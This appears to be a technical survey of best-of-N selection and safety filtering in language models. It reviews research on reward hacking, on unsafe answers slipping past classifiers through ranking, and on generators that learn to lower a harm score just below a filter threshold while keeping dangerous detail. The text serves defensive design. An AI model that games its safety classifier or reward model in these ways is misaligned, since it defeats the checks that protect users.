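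*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the candidate with the best score is often the one whose quality the scoring model most overestimated. The same process produces safety hacking when a system filters candidates before ranking them.

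### What a small divergence protects

Researchers often measure how far selection moves the system from the generator's own behaviour, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each released answer has a ratio, which is the probability that the system releases it divided by the probability that the generator writes it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over released answers, and it is zero if selection changes nothing.

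Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give the standard bound:

KL divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms. They credit it to Beirami and colleagues, who assumed a finite set of possible answers and a different score for each. The limit is about 0.64 for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. This slow growth is one reason why people regard best-of-N as a gentle way to change a model's behaviour.

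Best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was under the generator, a fact that *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses in a proof. The system can release only an answer it has drawn, and it draws only N answers. If the generator writes a working weapon recipe once in a million answers, best-of-16 will release one at most 16 times in a million, however bad the classifier is.

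Bounding the divergence protects users from harms that the generator rarely produces, but not from those it produces fairly often. If 1% of answers are harmful but the classifier rates them exceptionally safe, best-of-16 releases one about 15% of the time, even though the divergence is no higher than 1.8. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any rate to the square root of half the divergence. For best-of-16 that limit is 96 percentage points, which is too large to protect users.

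The bound also doesn't depend on what the score measures, so a system that picked the most harmful of 16 answers would have the same limit of 1.8. If 90% of the generator's answers to a prompt are unsafe, staying close to the generator is undesirable.

### Where true quality peaks and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its labels, and selected answers using those imperfect copies. Pushing a copy's score higher at first improved the gold score but eventually reduced it, an effect they called overoptimisation.

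The gold score followed a curve whose coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the imperfect reward model, so the results were fairly predictable. Larger generators gained less from selection than smaller ones, but the gap between the two scores was about the same, and the gold score peaked at a similar divergence.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation. In their online summary, they therefore warn against using divergence to compare methods. Since the gold standard was itself a model, the experiment shows how one model's preferences depart from another's, but it doesn't show at what N people would start to rate the selected answers lower.

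Later theory explains the rise and fall. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-N with a better system and measure the difference in average true reward, which they call regret. If rewards run from 0 to 1, and constants and logarithms are left out, their bound is

regret ≤ C/N + ε√N.

C is the coverage, which is large if the better system relies on answers the generator rarely produces. ε is the reward model's typical error on the generator's ordinary answers. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates, but the second term grows because the candidates include more unusual answers, on which the reward model is less reliable.

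With C close to 1 and ε = 0.001, both terms are 0.01 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the first is nearly zero, but the second has grown to 0.1. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N actually gets worse at this rate. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell.

The guarantee is somewhat better when every answer is either safe or unsafe. An ideal system would release only the generator's safe answers, making each 1/(1 − p) times as likely as before, or 1.25 times for p = 0.2 and 10 times for p = 0.9. Huang and colleagues prove that the first term shrinks exponentially with N when this ratio has a fixed limit. For p = 0.9 it shrinks like e^(−N/10), close to the 0.9^N of the perfect-classifier case. The second term still grows with N.

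Khalaf and colleagues show that as N increases, true quality can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They prove that it changes direction at most once, whatever the true measure of quality.

That is too general. In a contrived example, a generator's answers are ranked from worst score to best, and the bottom 37% are safe, the next 62% unsafe, the next 0.99% safe and the top 0.01% unsafe. The share of safe releases is 38% with one draw, 6% with five, 94% with 500 and under 1% with 50,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold if quality has a single peak or dip across the range of scores, as in the table above.

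If the true score has a single peak as N grows, a developer can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best N from a sample of answers that have both the model's score and the true score. For safety, that means paying people to judge the sample, which must include enough of the rare, high-scoring answers to show the true score falling. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where the peak lies for each prompt.

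### Pessimistic selection

Another remedy is to change the selection rule so that a large N does less damage. Pessimistic selection discounts a high score from the reward model when there is little evidence to support it.

Huang and colleagues' version first draws N answers and uses their scores to set a cut-off. It then draws new answers one by one and releases the first one it accepts. It rejects any answer that scores below the cut-off, and the chance of accepting an answer above it rises in proportion to how far the score exceeds the cut-off. A separate caution setting limits how many times more likely any answer can become, and this limit does not depend on how many answers the system draws.

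With the right caution setting, regret falls to about ε√C, which matches the best that any method can guarantee with the same reward model. In the earlier example, regret is about 0.001, compared with 0.01 for best-of-N. If the system accepts none of its N new answers, it releases one more without checking the score, so it should be changed to abstain at that point before anyone uses it for safety.

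Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule. The system draws N answers, keeps a fixed top share of them, and releases one of those at random. If it keeps the top 1/M, no answer becomes more than about M times as likely, even when N is very large.

For both prompts in the table, picking at random from the best 80 of 1,000 answers releases an unsafe answer about 1.3% of the time. Releasing the single best answer does so 63% of the time. This improvement requires the generator to write 1,000 answers per request, and the rule fails if too few of them are safe. If only 1% are safe, about 70 of the top 80 will be plainly unsafe, and the system will usually release one of them.

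Soft best-of-N is a less drastic change. It picks a candidate at random, but the probability of picking a candidate rises exponentially as its score improves, so large differences in score matter much more than small ones. At one setting, a candidate with a harm score of 0.08 is about 540 times as likely to be released as one at 0.71, but only 1.2 times as likely as one at 0.10. Aminian and colleagues find, in theory and in experiments, that this smoothing reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor. However, the system sometimes releases a worse answer even though the classifier correctly ranked it lower.

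In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply pessimism to each answer's score:

cautious score = reward score − λ × (prediction error).

The prediction error comes from a small network trained on the generator's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unusual ones, so a large error suggests that the reward score may be unreliable. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

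The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning problems. The small network was trained only on GSM8K. The table shows accuracy at the best N and at N = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
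| Reward score with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the fall on GSM8K but only reduced it on BIG-Bench Hard. There, ignoring the reward score and choosing the most typical answer gave the best results.

Penalising unusual answers would be a risky rule for safety. Typical answers to a mathematics problem may well be correct, but if 90% of the generator's answers to a prompt are unsafe, the typical answer is unsafe. The penalty could then push the system towards the harm it is supposed to avoid.

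### Why best-of-N can be both suboptimal and near-optimal

Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N is suboptimal, even with the best choice of N. Sriraman and Block conclude that, with a well-chosen N, it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Both results can hold because Huang and colleagues measure average true reward, whereas Sriraman and Block measure win rate. The win rate is the chance that the released answer is better than a fresh answer from the generator, with a tie counting as half a win.

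A system can have a high win rate against the generator even if its answers are worse on average. Suppose its answers are better by 0.005 in 99 cases out of 100 and worse by 0.8 in the other. It wins 99% of comparisons, but average quality falls slightly. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N is suboptimal using cases that depend on rare answers with very different true rewards, which have a large effect on the average but little effect on the win rate.

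The two papers also measure the reward model's errors differently. Huang and colleagues use the squared difference between the model's score and the true reward. Sriraman and Block use how often the model picks the worse of two typical answers. They argue that their measure is closer to how people train reward models, since raters usually compare answers and don't assign true numerical rewards.

If every answer is either safe or unsafe, the two measures agree:

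win rate = 1/2 + (safe share after selection − safe share before selection)/2.

If selection raises the safe share from 80% to 99%, the win rate is 59.5%, just short of the 60% that a perfect system would reach. The more favourable result is therefore the relevant one for a safety floor that only counts unsafe answers. If the developer cares how severe the harm is, average reward matters again, because a win rate counts a catastrophic answer and one slightly worse than its competitor as the same loss.

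"Optimal" here means only that no other way of using the same generator and the same imperfect reward model can guarantee a better worst-case result. The residual unsafe rate can still be high. Sriraman and Block also find that best-of-N still gets worse when N is too large, so they propose choosing at random from the top-scoring share of answers.

### A test on unsafe answers

Much of the experimental work on best-of-N uses mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested whether selection reduces unsafe answers. They used student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each trained to imitate a stronger model's answers and its reasoning about a safety policy, which is a form of distillation.

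A student that gave an unsafe answer often gave safe answers to the same prompt on other attempts. In many of these failures, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe. Choosing among several answers can therefore help a great deal, provided the system can identify the safe ones.

Pathmanathan and Huang suspected that the student model's unsafe answers were left over from before its safety training, so they chose among eight candidates without using a safety classifier. For each candidate, they compared the internal activations of the trained and original students at the answer's final token, then released the candidate for which the activations differed most.

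The table compares several selection rules against drawing a single answer, with results averaged over 42 combinations of teacher and student. DAN, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT are safety benchmarks, and MMLU tests general knowledge. All changes are relative, so a 30% fall could be from 40% to 28%.

| Measure | Random choice | Perplexity | Self-certainty | Least like the original student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
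| Successful attacks, DAN | +1.5% | +26.2% | +46.2% | −28.2% |
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | −0.3% | +31.8% | +75.5% | −31.3% |
| Successful attacks, StrongREJECT | +2.6% | +8.0% | +87.2% | −35.4% |
| GSM8K score | −1.6% | +5.1% | +6.0% | −7.6% |
| MMLU score | −1.0% | +1.7% | −5.8% | −11.4% |

Perplexity measures how improbable text is according to a model, and self-certainty measures how confident the model's predictions are. Both are popular ways to choose answers to mathematics problems, and both improved the GSM8K score here, but they also made attacks more successful. A student's confidence in an answer was evidently a poor indicator of its safety, which supports the worry about favouring typical answers.

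The method that reduced unsafe answers cut them by about a third. With eight independent candidates and a perfect classifier, a prompt that produces unsafe answers half the time would lead to an unsafe release only 0.4% of the time. The actual improvement was much smaller, which must be due to prompts on which nearly all answers were unsafe, mistakes in the selection, or both. The paper's averages don't separate these causes.

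Choosing the most effective layer of activations for each model and benchmark would have cut successful attacks by 42 to 56%. These figures are upper limits, since a developer wouldn't know the best layer in advance. A relative drop of 11.4% on MMLU would matter to many users, though the paper calls the loss of general ability minimal.

The benefit also depended on the model's training. On models given a further round of reinforcement learning, selection still reduced successful attacks by 22 to 48%. On models with ordinary instruction training, the change ranged from a 2.3% fall to a 0.5% rise. In a small test with PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt based on the model's answers, the success rate fell from 68% to 66% on one student and stayed at 18% on another.

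A version of Llama Guard judged the safety of the answers. The researchers had also used it to filter the training data and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so any harm it consistently misses would not show up in the results. The selection rules didn't use its scores, so the comparison between rules is more trustworthy than if the judge had also picked the answers.

### Letting the selector decline every candidate

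A selector will release the least bad of several bad answers unless the developer lets it reject them all. An ordinary reward model can't determine when to reject them all, because developers usually train it on pairs of answers labeled by which one is better. Adding 10 to every score would leave all those comparisons unchanged, so no particular score marks where an answer becomes acceptable.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix this by changing the question put to raters. As well as choosing between answers, a rater can reject them all, which the paper calls the outside option. The reward model gives rejection a score of 0 and learns the other scores relative to it. For two answers with scores R₁ and R₂, the chance that a rater picks the first is

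exp(R₁) / (1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where the 1 stands for rejecting both. A positive score means that a rater is more likely to accept the answer than to reject it. A score of about 1.1 means that acceptance is three times as likely as rejection. To apply this to safety, a developer would ask raters whether any of the answers was safe enough to release.

A fixed threshold of 0 is still not strict enough when N is large, because the best of many bad answers is more likely to score above 0 by mistake. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as N grows. They first find hard prompts, for which the reward model accepts few of 150 sampled answers. If F(t) is the share of answers to these prompts that score at or below t, the threshold t for N candidates satisfies

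F(t)^N = F(0).

Suppose 3% of answers to hard prompts score above 0, the threshold for passing. If the system generates 32 candidates and keeps the same threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 62%. To bring that chance back to 3%, the system has to accept only about the top 0.1% of scores.

The system can also generate candidates in batches and stop as soon as one passes. If none does, it abstains or hands the request to a person.

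Rho and Lee tested the method by having a small language model write film reviews. Positive reviews counted as acceptable, and a sentiment classifier provided both the ground truth and the simulated ratings. With standard best-of-N and an acceptance threshold of 0, false acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, even though average quality improved. Using two batches of 16 with the stricter thresholds reduced false acceptances to 63, 70% fewer than standard best-of-N at N = 32. Average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1.

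Pure selection would release more bad reviews than the 210 false acceptances, which exclude those that the reward model scored below 0. The paper's false positive rate of 54.1% implies about 390 unacceptable winners at N = 32. Pure selection would have released all of them, whereas even a simple threshold of 0 would have withheld about 180.

The counts are also hard to turn into rates. Rho and Lee report a test set of 1,000 prompts, but 210 false acceptances and a precision of 88% imply about 1,750 accepted reviews. Comparing 210 with 63 is still informative if both counts come from the same set.

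Film reviews differ greatly from dangerous advice, and the method has a limit that would matter more for safety. The reward model's scores determine both which prompts count as hard and where the threshold is set, so a disguised unsafe answer that gets one of the highest scores will pass the stricter threshold too.

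## Combining a filter with ranking or training

Constrained best-of-N uses a classifier to filter out unsafe responses and a reward model to pick the most useful one that remains. The reward model's ranking also affects safety, and can make the system much less safe than the classifier's error rate suggests, or somewhat safer.

### How ranking changes the residual unsafe rate

Suppose 39% of a generator's drafts are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the other 60%. A plain filter that regenerates until a draft passes releases a random passing draft, so 1 in 40 of its answers (2.5%) is unsafe.

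When the reward model ranks N drafts, the chance of releasing an unsafe one is at least 1 − (1 − e)^N, where e is the share of all drafts that are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. With e = 1%, this gives the figures mentioned earlier, 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500, even though the filter makes the same mistakes as before.

That is the worst arrangement. Wachi and colleagues also derive bounds for cases in which safe and unsafe answers both reach high reward scores. Pick any score t. Let A be the share of all drafts that are safe, pass the filter and score above t, and let B be the same share for unsafe drafts. The system must release an unsafe answer if the N draws include an unsafe draft above t and no safe one, so

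chance of an unsafe release ≥ (1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N.

If A = 0.1% and B = 1%, the chance at N = 100 is at least 57%. In the opposite case, the draws include a safe draft above t and no unsafe one, and the system must release a safe answer. This gives an upper limit:

chance of an unsafe release ≤ 1 − (1 − B)^N + (1 − A − B)^N.

If A = 5% and B = 0.01%, the chance at N = 100 is at most 1.6%, lower than the plain filter's 2.5%. Ranking helps or harms depending on whether safe or unsafe answers are more common near the top of the reward scale.

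Wachi and colleagues use "contamination" for the unsafe answers that pass the filter and "amplification" for the extra weight that ranking gives them. A filter's error rate measures only contamination.

Ranking can amplify unsafe outputs even when the filter and reward model are accurate on average. In one of the paper's constructions, a generator has two possible answers to a prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and writes the unsafe one with a small probability, say 0.1%. The filter passes both, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. Both the filter and the reward model are nearly perfect on average, yet ranking about 3,000 draws gives a 95% chance of releasing the unsafe answer. The size of the score difference doesn't matter, because ranking uses only the order of the scores. A chatbot is unlikely to draw 3,000 answers, and at N = 16 the chance is only 1.6%, but that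 is still 16 times the rate for a single draw.

The paper's toy problem uses the percentages from the first example. Safe answers have a true quality of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe answers that pass the filter. The unsafe share of released answers rises from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, and their average true quality falls from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the passing answers keeps the unsafe share near 2.3% at every N.

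When Wachi and colleagues applied the same noise of 0.2 to safe and unsafe answers, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32. The damage therefore comes from a reward model that makes bigger mistakes on unsafe answers than on safe ones, not from a large N itself.

### The same answers under two reward models

The language-model experiment in the same paper shows a milder effect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. The filter, Llama Guard 3, passed only answers it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. The researchers then ranked the passing answers with one of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork, keeping the answers and the filter's decisions fixed.

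| Released answers judged unsafe | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Best of 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| of which no safe answer had passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| of which an unsafe answer outranked a safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The last two rows separate unsafe releases that occur because the system has no safe alternative from those caused by ranking mistakes. The rows don't quite add up because of rounding. With a single draw, every unsafe release is of the first kind. With 256 draws, a safe answer has almost always passed the filter too, so nearly all the remaining unsafe releases are ranking mistakes. The developer could halve the unsafe rate here by changing the reward model, without changing the filter.

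Beaver's reward model comes from Safe RLHF, a training method that scores helpfulness and harm with separate models, so it probably learned little about penalizing harmful answers that did what the user asked. Using this kind of reward model behind a filter was the worse choice in this test, although it follows naturally from the idea that the filter handles safety.

The HarmBench classifier, rather than people, labeled the answers for safety. When other researchers tried this classifier as a filter, it rejected most of the correct factual answers. An "unsafe release" in the table is an answer that Llama Guard passed and HarmBench labeled unsafe. Some of these answers may be harmless, and a harmful answer that both classifiers miss counts as safe. GPT-5-mini's combined scores for safety and usefulness also fell for Beaver's winners as N grew, which supports the direction of the result but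 not its exact size.

### More candidates mean fewer abstentions

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of an imperfect judge by experimenting with simulated robots. Their model turned camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, it proposed N short movements, and a physics simulator predicted whether each would break a safety rule, such as by touching a simulated human hand. The researchers deliberately put errors into this simulator, then checked the chosen movement in an error-free copy.

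One of their rules is the same as constrained best-of-N. It keeps the movements predicted to be safe, picks the one that makes the most progress on the task, and does nothing if no movement looks safe. The researchers recorded decisions with 75 candidate movements each and applied the rule to the first N candidates in each decision. When the predicted positions of objects had random errors of about 10 centimetres, the number of decisions that led to an undetected unsafe movement rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

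Khattar and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger supply of movements that look safe and score well but break a rule. Fewer abstentions may account for part of it, because the researchers' count leaves out decisions in which no movement looked safe. The 75 candidates include the first five, so any decision with a safe-looking movement at N = 5 also has one at N = 75, and abstentions can only fall or stay level as N grows. In some of the 66 additional cases, a robot with only five candidates might have stayed still.

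In language model experiments by Wachi and colleagues, a system with ShieldGemma as the filter and Beaver as the reward model abstained on 14.2% of prompts at N = 1 and 1.3% at N = 256. The unsafe share of released answers rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. As a share of all prompts, unsafe answers rose more steeply, from about 10% to about 15%, because the system answered prompts that it would have declined at N = 1. All the prompts came from collections of harmful requests, so many of the lost abstentions were probably correct. A developer who sees refusals fall after raising N should check which prompts the system has started to answer.

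More candidates can still help. Across all 60 robot tasks, using a rule that weighed safety against progress, the share of attempts with a violation fell from 10.3% at N = 1 to 9.1% at N = 75. An error-free simulator would have lowered it to 4.5%, so the simulator's errors eliminated about four-fifths of the possible reduction. On some tasks, more candidates increased violations. When the robot had to put down a banana, the share rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50, but each setting had only ten attempts, and the researchers chose this task to illustrate the problem.

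### Limiting how strongly ranking can favour an answer

One remedy is to limit how much ranking changes the mix of answers that pass the filter. Let u be the unsafe share of passing drafts, 2.5% in the first example. For each released answer, take the number of times likelier it became compared with a random pick from the passing drafts, and let C be the average of these ratios. Wachi and colleagues prove that

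difference between the unsafe release rate and u ≤ √((C − 1) × u × (1 − u)).

If C = 1, ranking changes nothing and the rate is exactly u. If u = 2.5% and C = 2, the rate is at most 18%. N does not appear in the formula, so a system that keeps C fixed can draw any number of answers without exceeding this limit.

Their method for controlling C, constrained pessimistic sampling, applies the pessimistic selection described earlier to the answers that pass the filter. It caps very high and very low reward scores, then picks an answer at random, favoring those with higher scores. A caution setting β determines how strongly the scores affect the choice, and C is at most 1 plus the range of the capped scores divided by β.

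In the toy problem, scores ranged from 0 to 4. With β = 1, the unsafe rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N tested, far below the formula's limit of 34%. With β = 0.02, the rate reached 15% at N = 8,192, because the method was again close to taking the top score.

The bound accounts for unsafe answers that pass the filter but can't reduce their share. If 10% of passing answers are unsafe, a method that stays close to a random pick will release an unsafe answer about 10% of the time. The bound also limits improvement as much as harm. When Skywork ranked 256 answers, 8.7% of the answers released by the cautious method were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for ordinary constrained best-of-N. Skywork tended to rank safe answers above unsafe ones, and the cautious method gave up part of that advantage.

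A developer who doesn't know how the reward model ranks unsafe answers should therefore prefer the cautious method. A developer who has measured this may do better by taking the top score, provided N stays within the range tested. At larger values of N, a few rare unsafe answers could still outrank everything else.

### Other ways to weigh safety against usefulness

Constrained best-of-N treats the safety score as pass or fail. Other methods subtract it from the reward or limit the total harm allowed in each answer.

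Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a penalty that applies only above a limit d:

score = reward − λ × max(harm − d, 0).

The harm score comes from a safety classifier, called a cost model in this method, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The system releases the candidate with the highest score. If at least one candidate has a harm score of d or less, and λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε, the released answer's harm score is at most d + ε. With rewards from 0 to 10, λ = 200 limits the excess over d to 0.05. The proof assumes that the safe candidate's reward is not negative. If rewards range from −10 to 10, λ must be twice as large to give the same limit.

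The guarantee fails when every candidate is over the limit, because the system still releases one, which may not be the least harmful. With λ = 200, a candidate with a harm score of 0.95 beats one at 0.91 if its reward is more than 8 points higher. A developer can fix this by withholding any winner whose harm score exceeds d + ε. The rule then works almost like constrained best-of-N and has the same weakness, since a harmful answer that the cost model scores as safe receives no penalty.

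A human expert reviewed the answer selected from ten candidates for each of 80 prompts. The expert rated 76 (95%) of the new generator's answers safe, compared with 49 (61%) for a generator trained with Safe RLHF. Selection probably explains little of this gap, because a similar gap appeared without it. In another of the paper's tests, which used prompts from the same collection and one answer per prompt, reviewers rated 93.6% of the new generator's answers safe and 64.0% of the Safe RLHF generator's.

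Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, limit average harm instead. Their method, LARA, ranks candidates by

score = reward − λ × harm,

and chooses λ so that average harm meets a budget. The developer collects several answers to each of a small set of prompts, gives more weight to answers with higher combined scores, and calculates the average harm. Raising λ can only lower this average, so a simple search finds the value at which it equals the budget.

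Like the other limits on averages, this budget does not rule out any individual answer. For one Llama model, the calibrated λ was 0.6, so an answer with one more unit of harm than another would rank above it if its reward was more than 0.6 higher.

The theory also describes a slightly different system, which picks answers at random with probabilities that depend on their combined scores. Best-of-N always picks the answer with the highest combined score, so its average harm has to be checked separately. In tests with two 3-billion-parameter models, the calibrated λ was close to the value at which best-of-N began to meet the budget. Chittepu and colleagues warn that calibration may be sensitive to differences between the calibration prompts and the prompts users send.

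Two evaluations of LARA gave different results. A separate pair of reward and cost models scored the answers as very harmful when ranking omitted the harm penalty, and as much safer when it included the calibrated penalty. When GPT-4o-mini rated answers to the same 1,024 prompts, changing λ from 0 to 2.0 made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini failed to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73. Their objection is fair, but the ratings would also have stayed flat if the penalty had mainly lowered the cost model's scores without making the answers much safer. Only human ratings could settle the question. Safe RLHF, which retrains the generator, did best in both evaluations.

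The "almost surely safe" method of Ji and colleagues tracks a budget within each answer. If the budget starts at 1.0 and the first three parts of an answer use up 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the remaining budget falls to 0.8, then 0.3, then −0.1. Once the budget reaches zero, the method treats the answer as infinitely bad, so an ideal system would choose another continuation before that point. The working system uses a large number instead of infinity.

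This approach requires a cost model that can score unfinished text and never assigns a negative cost, because a negative cost for later harmless text could offset earlier harm. The guarantee holds only relative to that model. If the model assigns no cost to a calm recommendation of a dangerous dose, the advice uses none of the budget and the answer counts as safe under the theorem.

The working system's search also selects for usefulness among partial answers within budget, so safety hacking seems possible here too. Wachi and colleagues' bounds don't apply because they require independent draws. The researchers suggest, but don't test, that a search which repeatedly steers towards high scores might amplify a filter's mistakes more strongly.

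| Method | What it limits | If every candidate scores badly |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained best-of-N | Harm score of each released answer | Abstains |
| Penalty above a limit | Harm score of each released answer, provided one candidate meets the limit | Releases the best-scoring candidate |
| Average-cost limit | Average harm score across prompts | Releases the best-scoring candidate |
| Budget within an answer | Total cost of each answer, for an ideal system | The working system can go over budget |

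All four limits apply to a model's harm score. Only constrained best-of-N includes abstaining in its rule, so it is the easiest of the four to check against a safety floor.

### Training the generator with the filter in view

A developer can also train the generator to suit the filter, most simply by rewarding drafts that pass. This reduces refusals but may not improve safety.

Suppose a generator writes 50 unsafe drafts in every 1,000, and the filter catches 45 of them. Training then reduces the unsafe drafts to 10 in every 1,000. If the filter would have caught all 40 of the drafts that training eliminated, 5 of the remaining 10 still pass, so a system that refuses after one rejection releases as many unsafe answers as before. A test of the generator alone would show an 80% drop in unsafe drafts. The filter's false acceptance rate would have risen from 10% to 50%, even though the filter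 was unchanged.

Rewarding drafts for passing can also push them towards the threshold. In the earlier example about household cleaners, a draft with a harm score of 0.62 fails a threshold of 0.5. The generator may learn to lower the score to 0.48 by changing a few words while leaving most of the dangerous detail in place. The classifier is least certain about answers near the threshold, so we expect false acceptances and false rejections to be most common there.

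Boundary Guidance, the method that Ball and Haupt propose in *Don't Walk the Line*, trains the generator to avoid this region. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward that favours answers far from the threshold. A simple reward with this effect is

reward = usefulness + |harm score − threshold|.

With a threshold of 0.5, a draft with a usefulness score of 0.60 and a harm score of 0.48 receives a reward of 0.62. A draft with a usefulness score of 0.55 and a harm score of 0.08 receives 0.97. Training therefore favours the second draft, which explains the hazard plainly and leaves out the quantities.

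Avoiding borderline answers can improve both safety and usefulness. A filter lets through unsafe answers that score just below its threshold and needlessly blocks safe answers that score just above it. If the generator shifts the scores of unsafe answers up and those of safe answers down, the system makes fewer errors of both kinds. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind and increase the other.

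Ball and Haupt report improvements in both safety and usefulness, including the fall in mean harmfulness described earlier. The judge, GPT-4.1, was a different model from the filter classifier, so the gain isn't simply a better score from the same classifier. The result is still an average from an automatic judge, not a residual unsafe rate.

The method relies on scores far from the threshold being correct. Training will also reward a disguised harmful answer that scores 0.05, because that score is far from the threshold. A reward that treats both sides of the threshold alike can also favour a plainly harmful draft at 0.95 over a borderline one. The filter will almost certainly block that draft, but if it fails, the user receives something worse than they would have without this reward. Anyone using such a reward should therefore also test the generator with the filter off.

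The safety model's own quality can matter more than the reward formula. Pandit and colleagues trained four generators, combining either the Safe RLHF cost model or their own with either the Safe RLHF training rule or their own penalty. Human reviewers then rated one answer per prompt:

| Cost model | Training rule | Rated safe | Rated safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% |
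| Safe RLHF | New penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | New penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Replacing the cost model alone helped more than replacing the training rule alone, and replacing both helped far more than expected from the separate gains. The old cost model was trained partly on comparisons, which required it to rank one answer as worse even when both were harmless. On 1,000 labelled examples, it caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. A cost model that flags nearly everything gives the generator little information about what makes an answer safe.

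The new cost model, trained on the same data for this comparison, flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones. The old model worked poorly for training, though it might be attractive as a final filter because it caught every unsafe answer. The prompts in the four-way test came from the researchers' own collection, so the size of the improvement may differ on other prompts.

Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the new penalty limits average harm during training. The trained generator can still write a harmful answer, even though the paper's title includes the word "certifiable".

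### An order for adding layers

Before adding any layer, a developer needs a set of answers labelled by people, or by a judge that plays no other part in the system. Without these labels, the developer cannot tell whether the system has become safer or has only learned to satisfy its own classifier.

A hard rejection filter is usually the best first layer. It is the only layer whose guarantee holds by construction, and the developer can update it without retraining the generator. At first, the system should generate one draft per request and refuse if the filter rejects it, because the residual unsafe rate is then easy to calculate and regeneration can't raise it. If the generator is so unsafe that the filter would reject most drafts, the developer has to train it to be safer first.

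Training is the sensible second layer when the filter refuses too much or when a filter failure would be intolerable. Developers should train the generator before tuning the ranking, because training changes which answers the generator writes and therefore which ones get the highest reward scores. If they tune the ranking first, they will have to tune it again after training.

Ranking should come last, with a small N and the right to abstain. The first few candidates recover many requests that a single draft would have lost. To choose N, the developer can draw a large batch of candidates for each test prompt once, then simulate smaller values by sampling from the batch, as Wachi and colleagues did with 100 random orderings. For each N, people label the winning answers and the best-scoring alternatives, and the developer counts three outcomes:

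- The system abstained.
- It released an unsafe answer and no safe one had passed.
- It released an unsafe answer although a safe one had passed.

If the second outcome is common, the developer needs a better generator or filter. If the third is common and becomes more so as N increases, the developer should change the reward model, select less strictly by score, or reduce N.

Layers can catch each other's mistakes only if those mistakes differ. Suppose two classifiers each miss 100 of 1,000 unsafe answers. If the misses are unrelated, only about 10 answers will get past both. If both miss the same 80, the second classifier catches only 20 of the answers the first missed. The developer can measure the overlap by running both on the labelled set.

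Shared errors are most likely when one classifier does several jobs. A generator trained against the filter's own classifier doesn't learn to avoid the harms that the classifier misses, and may learn to write more of them. Filters and reward models can also both miss harmful advice written in a calm, professional tone. A judge built from the same data as the filter won't reveal either problem. It is therefore better to train with one classifier, filter with another and have people judge the results, even if one of the classifiers is slightly less accurate.

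Each change makes some earlier measurements out of date:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New classifier or threshold | False acceptances, false rejections, abstentions, and unsafe winners after ranking |
| New reward model | Unsafe winners at the N in use |
| Larger N | Abstentions and unsafe winners, counted per request and per released answer |
| Retrained generator, or one with a new tool | Everything above, and the unsafe rate with the filter switched off |

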